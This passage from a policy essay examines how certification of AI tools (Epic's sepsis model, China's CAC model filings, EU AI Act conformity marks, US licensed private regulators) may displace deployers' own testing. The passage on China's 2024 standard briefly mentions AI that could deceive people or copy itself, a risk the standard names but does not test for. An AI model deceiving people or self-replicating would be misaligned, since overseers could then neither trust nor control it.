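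Even so, a hospital could have read the public summary, seen that it reported no clinical study, and chosen another product or tested this one more carefully. The FDA had cleared devices both with and without reported clinical studies, so a buyer who checked only whether a device was on the list would have missed the difference.

### A sepsis model without a certificate

The best-known failure of medical AI involved a tool that was not on the FDA's list. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat early. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals used it.

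In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an area under the curve of 0.63, meaning that the model gave a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher risk score than one without 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic's own figures were between 76% and 83%, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

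Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so the model missed about 47 of the roughly 70 patients with sepsis in every 1,000 stays.

Epic disputed the study, and much of the gap in results came from different definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a doctor had intervened, since a warning is no help by then. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

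These figures describe an old version of the model. Epic overhauled it in 2022, changed its definition of sepsis onset, and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use, according to the health news site STAT. A later study of the original model found that its performance varied across nine hospitals in one network. The researchers thought such models might be most useful where patients are less severely ill, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

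Hundreds of hospitals thus used the same weak model, although no certifier had endorsed it. They had adopted it because it came with software they already owned. This was a correlated failure without certification, and an outside check might have limited the damage.

It is less clear whether a certifier would have caught the problem. If it had accepted Epic's definition of sepsis and data from the same three health systems, it would have found an accuracy of around 80% and probably approved the model.

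### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues published the first detailed figures in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that they used 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, mostly to predict inpatients' outcomes or identify high-risk outpatients. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning that a model works worse for some groups of patients than others.

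Testing was more common among hospitals that had built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 24% of the hospitals using models got them only from their health-records supplier. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals skip testing because of its cost, a lack of technical skill, or a belief that nobody requires it.

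The following year, the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a government brief based on the same survey. The table shows how the 2024 figures varied among hospitals that used predictive AI.

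| Hospitals | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most models for bias |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Customers of the leading record supplier | 80% | 64% |
| Customers of other suppliers | 52% | 45% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% |

The gap in accuracy testing between system hospitals and independent hospitals is widening. In one year, the share testing for accuracy rose by ten percentage points among system hospitals and fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones.

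In 2024, 82% of hospitals had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, 15% said they didn't know, and hardly any said they had tested none. The person answering was usually the chief information officer, who should know whether anyone had tested the models.

The survey figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and the survey did not ask how thorough the tests were. It also counted tests that used data from the whole health system. If a chain of 50 hospitals ran one such test, all 50 could truthfully answer yes, so there are far fewer independent tests than hospitals reporting them.

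### What a label does to trust

If these tools carried an official certificate, hospitals might test them less. Nobody has studied this in hospitals, but psychologists have studied how labels affect ordinary people. In three studies, *Beyond Black Boxes* found that people trusted an AI system more, and were more willing to use it, when it carried a simple certification label. Much of the increase in willingness came from a stronger belief that the system was reliable. An earlier survey of 302 people, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (2023), found a similar effect that was larger when the stakes were high, as they usually are in medicine.

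Experimental results are mixed. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, except that they raised trust among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. This suggests that a label from a respected agency would affect people more than one from an unknown company. A label may also reduce trust. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) studied labels about data security and privacy, and found that people had moderate trust in unlabeled products.

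Higher trust is only the first step toward mechanistic reliance. Most people in these studies could not have tested an AI system themselves, so a label could not have led them to test less. The experiments do not show whether a hospital's data scientists would respond differently.

### Displacing a check or supplying one

The first section's example of 100 deployers and a hidden flaw can be adjusted to fit the survey. Suppose that 100 independent hospitals consider the same flawed tool and that 41 test it, each with a 5% chance of missing the flaw. On average, about two of those 41 are exposed, along with all 59 that don't test, for a total of 61. Now suppose a certifier with a 2% chance of missing the flaw examines the tool first, and every hospital stops testing in response. The average number exposed is then two.

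| 100 hospitals of this kind | Share that test | Average exposed without a certifier | Average exposed if certification ends all local testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 61 | 2 |
| In a system | 76% | 28 | 2 |

Even in the worst case for local testing, certification lowers the average for independent hospitals unless the certifier misses more than 61% of flaws, and for system hospitals unless it misses more than 28%. Concentration is also a weaker objection than when every hospital tested, because without a certifier at least 59 of the independent hospitals fail together whenever the tool is flawed.

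The sepsis model shows where this calculation could go wrong. A certifier can reasonably hope to miss only 2% of flaws that are the same everywhere, such as software that misreads scans from one brand of scanner. But a national certifier could easily miss more than 28% of the flaws that depend on a hospital's own patients, which are best found in that hospital's records. A large hospital system that stopped testing because its tools were certified would then be worse off, while an independent hospital that had never tested would still benefit.

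Certification would mostly give independent hospitals a check they lack, but in large systems it would put at risk existing testing that they have the staff to do well. The survey cannot show how much testing would be lost because it does not separate FDA-authorized tools from the rest. It would be easy to add a question that does, and a lower rate of testing for authorized tools would be the first direct evidence that certification displaces hospitals' own testing.

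A certifier can also make local checking part of what it certifies. The American College of Radiology, which represents more than 40,000 radiologists and related specialists, plans to accredit radiology practices for how well they oversee their own AI tools. A practice that stopped checking its tools would then lose its accreditation.

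## China's list of approved generative AI models

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, keeps a list of generative AI services for the general public. The list had 1,245 entries at the end of October 2026. Getting onto it is officially called "filing", but a company gets its filing number only after regulators have tested its model.

### Which services have to file

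The duty to file comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC and six other central government agencies issued in July 2023. A service must file if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, but it clearly covers a chatbot that anyone can use. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are both on the list, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

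The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A bank that uses a model to help its own staff judge loans does not have to file, nor does a hospital whose doctors use one internally. The system therefore excludes some of the uses for which a deployer would most want a reliable certificate.

China regulates AI through separate rules like these, on top of its general laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. The series began with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and reached services that imitate human interaction in 2026, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026). Services that imitate human interaction already go through the same filing system, and one completed its filing in September or October 2026.

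### From self-assessment to filing number

Guangzhou's industry bureau explains to local companies how to file a model in its *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. A company gets a form from the provincial internet office, assesses its own model and writes a safety report. It submits the report with its service agreement, rules for labeling training data, blocked keywords and test questions. It also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters and one without, which should let reviewers see how the model behaves on its own.

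The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the model passes, the file goes to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents and the technology again before issuing a number. A company that fails can change the model and resubmit.

The detailed requirements come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which first set them out in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). The current version is a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654), which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published in 2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025.

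Under the 2024 document, a company could assess itself or hire an outside agency. If it assessed itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment had to sign the report. The signatures make it harder for a company to blame a junior employee for a false report, but the company writing the report still wants its model approved.

### What the test questions cover

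The provider writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which must cover 31 listed risks.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions on each |
|---|---|---|
| Political and other prohibited content, such as inciting subversion, harming the national image or promoting violence | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 |
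| Violations of other people's rights, such as invading privacy or endangering health | 7 | 20 |
| Answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine | 2 | 20 |

The provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random for people to grade and another 1,000 for software to grade. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

In a separate test of refusals, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and at most 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample must include questions on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot pass by making the model refuse every question on a sensitive subject.

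The 90% threshold applies to the average, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a provider with 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 140 on violations of other people's rights. A model that answers all 140 badly and the rest well scores 93% and passes. The regulators' own tests might catch this, but the Guangzhou guide doesn't describe what those tests contain.

The 2024 document also urged providers to be careful about AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and about people using AI to write malware or create biological and chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the advice. A filing number is therefore mainly evidence about what a service will say, including whether its answers are politically acceptable, and much weaker evidence about what the model could help somebody do.

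Providers may make the same errors because they all prepare for the same 31 risks. Each writes its own questions, so the tests vary more than they would under a single national exam, but none of them will cover a danger that the list leaves out. The standard may also make training data more alike, since every provider is supposed to drop any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

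### The clause on filed foundation models

Many companies build their services on a foundation model, a large model that can be adapted to many tasks. TC260-003 required providers using another firm's foundation model to choose one "that has been filed with the main oversight department". This came close to hard-wiring, because it made the regulator's verdict on a model a condition for every company that built on it. The American registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues has a similar requirement.

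The clause had less legal force than its wording suggests. The Interim Measures require only that foundation models have "lawful sources". TC260-003 was a technical document, and regulators used it to assess services. *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes documents of this type as provisional but widely followed. A company could report that it did not meet a provision, as long as it explained why. But a company that needs a regulator's approval has a strong reason to follow the regulator's preferred document, whatever its formal status.

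TC260 dropped the clause from the draft national standard it published in May 2024, less than three months after the technical document, and the final standard omits it too. According to Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, regulators were responding to objections from the AI industry and many experts, and providers could now build on open models such as Llama 3. Providers may have less freedom than that, because reviewers could still reject a service for its choice of model. The standard is also only recommended, as the "T" in GB/T indicates. Still, TC260 began to reverse itself far sooner than American regulators, who took almost eighty years to begin removing credit ratings from bank rules.

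### A lighter route for services that call a filed model

A second rule still favors filed models. A company can register with its local internet office instead of completing a national filing if its application directly calls a filed model, for example through an interface that sends users' questions to the model and returns its answers. The Guangzhou guide exempts these companies from submitting a safety assessment report, but they must still submit their blocked keywords and test questions.

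Registration is growing faster than filing. The table combines October 2026 figures from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) with earlier figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
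| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026 alone, 224 applications were new to the register, compared with 133 new filings.

The lighter route gives developers a reason to file even without the old clause. Customers that call a filed model can skip the report, but those that build on an unfiled one would presumably have to assess and file their own service. A filed model is therefore worth more to customers than an equally safe unfiled one. This is a mild version of Partnoy's regulatory license, because customers may still choose the unfiled model if they pay for an assessment.

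### Do deployers still have to check?

The exemption for public services that call a filed model is designed to replace some of the deployer's due diligence. A company that builds a small chatbot on DeepSeek probably could not assess the underlying model better than DeepSeek can. But the company adds its own instructions, documents and filters, which can change the chatbot's answers, and nobody tested that combination when DeepSeek filed.

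The Interim Measures make the provider of a service responsible for its content as the producer, and regulators can suspend the service in serious cases. Filing the underlying model doesn't remove this responsibility, so a careful company would keep testing. Two lawyers, Zhu and Lü (2026), write in *企业AI备案了吗？* that companies often give too little weight to the question of whether they may launch a product as soon as they have connected a model to it.

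Some deployers record the filing status of the models they use. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for AI projects on campus, requires anyone who adapts an existing model to give its name and source and state whether it has been filed, by whom, when and under what number. The form also has a box for unfiled models, so the university can learn about them without automatically ruling them out.

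TC260 has also begun to write guidance for users. In January 2026 it asked for comments on a draft of general principles, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), which two of China's largest banks helped to write. Finding out whether registered companies now test less than they would have otherwise would take a survey like the one that asked American hospitals about their predictive models.

### How many applications depend on each model

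The CAC's notice gives the total number of registered applications but not how many call each filed model. A flaw in one model could affect hundreds of products if most of the 955 applications call the same three or four models, but far fewer if they are spread over a hundred.

Every launched application must show the name and number of the filed or registered service it uses, either in a prominent place or on its product page. Researchers could collect these notices and count how many applications use each service, much as Janovsky and colleagues counted references between chip certificates. A flaw in a model would then be easier to trace to the products that use it than the ROCA flaw was.

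The count would miss some dependence because a company can adapt another firm's open model and file the result as its own service. Two entries on the list may therefore share the same weaknesses. The 2025 standard makes it optional to disclose the foundation model prominently.

Evidence on the wider market is mixed. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* analyzed a larger official list of generative algorithms, which had 3,739 entries in April 2025. Alibaba had the most, with 66, or less than 2%. About 2,000 companies offered generative AI to the public, and about 650 of them had built tools for other businesses. But these counts don't reflect how many people use each entry. *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设*, by the law scholars Chen and Dong (2025), describes the market for general-purpose models as a mixture of low-level competition and structural monopoly, which would fit a market with many suppliers,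 a few of them dominant.

### Updates and withdrawals

A filing can also go out of date. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* notes that the list tracks model families rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share the entry "DeepSeek". The standard requires the provider to organize a new in-house assessment after an important update.

The CAC reported only one changed record in September and October 2026, although the list had more than 1,100 services. Developers update their models far more often than that, so the great majority of updates evidently do not change the public record. A deployer who looks up a filing number learns that regulators once approved a model of that name, and has to ask the developer what has changed since.

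The Interim Measures allow a filing to be canceled but don't explain what would happen to applications that call the model. If their registrations depended on the filing, these applications would all have to switch models at once, a cliff effect. The latest notice mentions no cancellations.

### Who the reviewers answer to

A Chinese developer cannot choose among competing certifiers as a bond issuer can, because it applies through the internet office where it is based and the CAC makes the final decision. However, a city that competes on the number of approvals has a reason to want its internet office to be helpful. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) advertised in January that the city had more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. This total does not show that Beijing's office is lenient, and the national review limits how much a lenient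 local office could achieve.

Developers also help write the test. Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft both the 2024 document and the 2025 standard, and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. These companies know more than most officials about how models fail, but they are unlikely to propose a test that their own models would not pass.

The history of the foundation-model clause is mixed evidence of capture. Developers with filed models helped draft the document that contained the clause, and the clause would have sent them business. They also helped draft the standard that dropped it, which benefited smaller firms that wanted to use unfiled open models. Each province's rejection rate and reasons for rejection would be better evidence of how strict its reviewers are than the number of services they have approved.

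## The EU AI Act's standards, notified bodies and public database

China's regulators test a chatbot before the public may use it, but under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, the company that makes an AI system usually does the testing itself. It checks the system against the legal requirements, signs a declaration that the system complies and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. An outside body examines only some systems before sale.

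The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, credit scoring or border control, or because it is a safety component of a product that may need outside approval anyway, such as a lift or a medical device.

### From the law to the CE mark

Software that ranks job applicants by their CVs is high-risk under the EU AI Act, because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that filters job applications. Vendors can claim an exemption for software that does minor tasks, such as sorting files by language, but not for software that profiles people, and ranking applicants counts as profiling.

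The vendor must manage the tool's risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, write instructions and ensure that a person can oversee the tool. The tool must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act doesn't specify.

Harmonized standards are supposed to supply such details. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Their joint committee writes the drafts. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the later steps. An annex links the standard's clauses to provisions of the law, consultants appointed by the Commission check the links, and the national bodies comment and vote. The Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only this citation creates the presumption of conformity with the matching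 legal requirements. Vendors may use other methods, but then they have to prove that those are good enough.

The table follows the CV tool through the whole process.

| Step | Who acts | Does an outsider examine the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Build the tool to meet the requirements | Vendor | No |
| Apply harmonized standards, where they exist | Vendor | No, although outsiders wrote the standards |
| Check the quality system and technical records | Vendor | No |
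| Sign the declaration and attach the CE mark | Vendor | No |
| Enter the tool in the EU database | Vendor | No |
| Use and monitor the tool | Employer | Only through its own results |
| Inspect tools already on sale | National authority | Yes, if it picks this tool |

The CE mark on a CV tool is therefore the vendor's own statement and not a certificate, though an employer could easily mistake it for one.

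In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out a self-assessment on software that reads emotions from faces, taken from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. Because the harmonized standards were not ready, the team used a questionnaire from the German research organization Fraunhofer. An earlier attempt had found, among other things, that the data included too little information on people's race and age to show whether the software worked equally well for everyone. The team then rebuilt the model, and testing it exposed further problems, including inconsistent performance, that a review of documents alone could have missed.

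The improved version met the questionnaire's criteria, but the team had examined only reliability and fairness, two of the questionnaire's six areas, partly for lack of time. The same people had rebuilt the software, chosen the areas and graded the result. They wanted to find problems, whereas a vendor in a hurry to sell could have gone no further than the documents.

### When an outsider has to assess the system

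Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people from their faces, follow a different rule. According to Article 43 of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), a vendor that has applied harmonized standards may either check the system itself or hire a notified body. Notified bodies are organizations, often private companies, that national authorities have designated to assess products. The vendor must use one if the standards do not exist or if it has followed only part of them.

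A harmonized standard therefore affects both how a vendor shows compliance and whether anybody checks its evidence. A vendor may follow the standard to save the cost of an outside assessment, even if it doubts that the standard makes the system safer. This resembles Partnoy's regulatory license.

For AI inside regulated products, the body that assesses the product also assesses the AI. If the product's rules let a manufacturer that follows harmonized standards assess its own product, the manufacturer can still do so when the product contains AI, provided it also follows standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

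Under the Act, a notified body can examine training data and run its own tests if the vendor's tests don't satisfy it. Its certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. To soften the cliff effect when a notified body loses its designation, the Act lets its certificates remain valid for nine months if the national authority sees no risk and another body agrees to take over.

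### What the employer still has to do

The CE mark does not remove the deployer's own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* lists. An employer must follow the CV tool's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The employer must also tell its workers' representatives and the applicants that it uses the tool. If the tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the employer must suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authorities, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

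Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The rule covers public bodies, private companies providing public services, and deployers of systems that judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A city government would have to assess the CV tool, but a supermarket chain using the same tool would not.

These duties do more to counter mechanistic reliance than O'Connor's 1936 speech, which reminded bank directors of their responsibilities. The Act requires the tool's design to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without question. Overseers must also have the authority to overrule the tool. An employer that ignores its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

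But none of this requires the employer to test the tool on its own applicants before buying it. The Act bases the employer's monitoring on the vendor's instructions, so the vendor largely decides how closely its customers monitor the tool.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and reads only the 50 that the tool ranks highest. If 38 of the other 950 applicants (4%) were good and wrongly rejected, the person overseeing the tool will never see them. A recruiter who read 50 rejected applications chosen at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 38. At five minutes each, reading them would take a little over four hours. Finding one wrongly rejected applicant would not prove a systematic fault, but it would be a reason to read more. An employer whose instructions do not include such a check could skip it and still appear to comply.

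Supervisors can check that a company has named an overseer, but they can't easily check whether that person ever disagrees with the tool. The EU's ban on mechanistic reliance on credit ratings has the same problem. Outside pressure may help more, because the Act entitles applicants to an explanation of the tool's role in decisions that significantly affect them, which gives rejected applicants something to challenge.

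### The database

The EU database covers Annex III systems and is public except for entries on policing, migration and border control. The vendor enters the system's purpose, a brief description of how it works, its declaration of conformity and its instructions for use. If a notified body assessed the system, the entry includes the certificate. Unlike China's list, the database is a registry of what vendors report, and nobody approves the entries.

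Public authorities may not use a high-risk system if they find it is missing from the database. They must also register their own use of each system, so a researcher could count how many public bodies depend on a particular CV tool. Private employers, which probably do most of the hiring with such tools, don't register their use. The Act also doesn't expressly require vendors to name the underlying model, so ten CV tools built on the same language model could look unrelated.

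Vendors that claim an exemption from the high-risk rules must also register. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty. Parliament and the member states kept it but dropped the requirement to summarize why the system qualifies. Vendors must still document their reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. The database will show the public only which exemption the vendor has claimed.

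### Where things stand in December 2026

The high-risk rules described so far do not yet bind vendors or employers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July, citing delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities. The rules for Annex III systems, including CV tools, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

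European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025, and that CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The first harmonized standard under the Act, EN 18286, appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The others are still in development.

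EN 18286 covers quality management, or how a vendor organizes its work. A CV vendor that follows it can claim the presumption of conformity for its procedures, but not for the tool's accuracy, training data or human oversight. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. It refers their developers to a code of practice, which carries no such presumption.

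The number of notified bodies designated under the Act is uncertain and probably small. National authorities designate them, and Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported in 2025 that some countries were late in appointing those authorities. The codes that define what each body may assess became law only in July 2026, and among Annex III systems they cover only biometric ones. As a stopgap, bodies already designated for products such as medical devices may assess the AI in those products if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

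The Omnibus also confirmed an exemption for older systems. If a vendor sells its first copy of a CV tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

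In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, while other critics complain that vendors can mostly check their own systems.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The EU has used the same legal mechanisms for medical devices since the 1990s, and they failed seriously in the case of breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone implants under a CE mark that depended on approval by a notified body, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, which had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. In March 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use.

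An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women in about 65 countries received PIP implants. In December 2011 the French government advised about 30,000 women in France to consider having theirs removed. A British government review found in 2012 that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence that they caused lasting illness.

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or tested an implant. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

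The EU Court of Justice ruled on the case in February 2017. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to fulfill its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages from one to be set under national law.

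Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court that June. In France, a court in Toulon had held TÜV liable in 2013 and awarded more than 1,600 women a first payment of about €3,000 each. An appeal court reversed the ruling in 2015, France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. TÜV argued throughout that PIP had deceived it too. In 2013, PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

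Surgeons could not have analyzed the gel themselves, so TÜV's certificate did not replace a check they would otherwise have made. The error still spread widely because one approval gave PIP access to the whole EU market. TÜV had mainly examined the company's procedures, which did not reveal what was in the implants.

In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits at least every three years. A new medical device regulation, adopted in 2017, made them compulsory at least every five years and required auditors to test samples. Notified bodies had to apply for designation again, and experts from the Commission and other countries joined the assessment. The stricter process created a shortage of notified bodies. National authorities had designated fewer than 40 by early 2023, and the EU extended the validity of many old certificates to 2027 or 2028 so that devices would stay available in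 hospitals.

The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits but does not require them to be unannounced. An AI vendor could repeat PIP's fraud by submitting one model for assessment and selling another. This swap would be easier to detect than PIP's use of industrial silicone, because an assessor could record a digital fingerprint of the approved model and compare it with that of the model on sale.

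### Who writes the standards, and who competes to check them

Critics object first that the standards will be vague. Bisconti and Galisai, who defend standards, accept that a general AI standard cannot set performance thresholds for every sector, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be dangerous in medical diagnosis. Two vendors could follow the same standard and sell CV-screening tools of very different quality. Bisconti and Galisai propose adding standards for each sector. A hiring standard, for example, might limit the gap between the rates at which men and women are wrongly rejected.

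More precise standards would have a cost, however, because a prescribed test can give every vendor the same blind spot.

The second objection concerns who writes the standards. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI standards process faces probe*, 2025). According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group complained that the public could not see who sat on the drafting committee, whose interests they represented or what they discussed in meetings, and that big technology companies prevailed. The European Commission replied that it reviews standards after CEN and CENELEC have developed them.

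The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The companies' presence on the committee does not prove capture, and the same is true in China, where developers also help draft the test. But outsiders who cannot read the minutes cannot tell whether a weak clause reflects a technical limit or a company's preference. The finished text is now easier to obtain. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that harmonized standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in reading them.

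Notified bodies also compete for business from the companies they assess, which can choose any suitable body in the EU. In 2012 journalists from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with obvious dangers and found bodies willing to help them get approval. In Gujarat, pollution auditors became much less lenient when someone other than the audited company chose them, paid them and rechecked their work. The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the vendors they assess and puts them under a national authority, but the vendor still chooses and pays the body.

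One argument for the system is that common tests and records let an authority compare two CV tools, or a new version of a tool with the old one. Bisconti and Galisai point out that without standards, each vendor would invent its own proof of safety and each assessor would have to judge it from scratch.

The presumption also does not excuse a vendor whose product causes harm. From 9 December 2026, new EU liability rules will explicitly cover software, and courts will presume a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements. The rules compensate for death, injury and damage to property or data, but not for missing out on a job. A rejected applicant would usually have to sue the employer under discrimination law, which gives employers a reason to check the tool whatever mark it carries.

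Authorities can also reopen a presumption of conformity. Under the AI Act, they can act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people. A member state can formally object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation. In 2015 the Commission restricted the presumption for a standard on earth-moving machinery because its section on driver visibility fell short of the law. Authorities would receive far fewer warnings about a bad hiring standard, because an applicant wrongly rejected by a CV tool usually never finds out, whereas construction accidents injure people and lead to official reports.

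## American laws and bills on AI verifiers, auditors and registries

In Europe, committees write the standards that notified bodies apply to AI products. Under several American laws and bills, the government would instead choose private assessors and let them choose their own tests. Much of the thinking behind these laws and bills goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, now at Johns Hopkins University.

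### Licensed private regulators

Clark and Hadfield argue that governments move too slowly, and have too little money, to regulate AI in detail. They propose that a government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write the rules, run the tests and compete for clients. If a regulator's clients had too many accidents, the government could revoke that regulator's license.

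In a fuller version published in 2026, *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance*, Hadfield and Clark explain that the regulators would compete on cost but not on strictness, because each would have to deliver the required results to keep its license.

Credit rating agencies also competed for clients under official approval, and the 2020 paper draws three lessons from their failure.

- **Fund the overseer.** The SEC recognized rating agencies in the 1970s without supervising them. When Congress gave it more power in 2006, it also barred the SEC from regulating how the agencies reached their ratings. After 2010 a new office at the SEC examined the agencies every year, but its public reports did not name those that had broken the rules.
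- **Keep the market competitive.** Moody's and S&P dominated the market even though the SEC recognized ten agencies. Clark and Hadfield would cap a regulator's market share if necessary.
- **Be able to withdraw a license.** So many rules and contracts relied on the largest agencies that nobody could believe a threat to drop one of them.

Competition can also make certifiers worse. Clark and Hadfield cite research on how S&P recovered from a blow to its reputation by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Their proposal therefore depends on the government being able to measure results and punish lenient regulators.

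A government can learn much less from counting AI disasters, which are supposed never to happen, than from counting car accidents. Suppose a private regulator has overseen ten powerful AI models for a year and none has caused a disaster. Even if each model had a 26% chance of causing one, there would be about a 5% chance (0.74^10) that none did, so a clean record would rule out only a very bad regulator.

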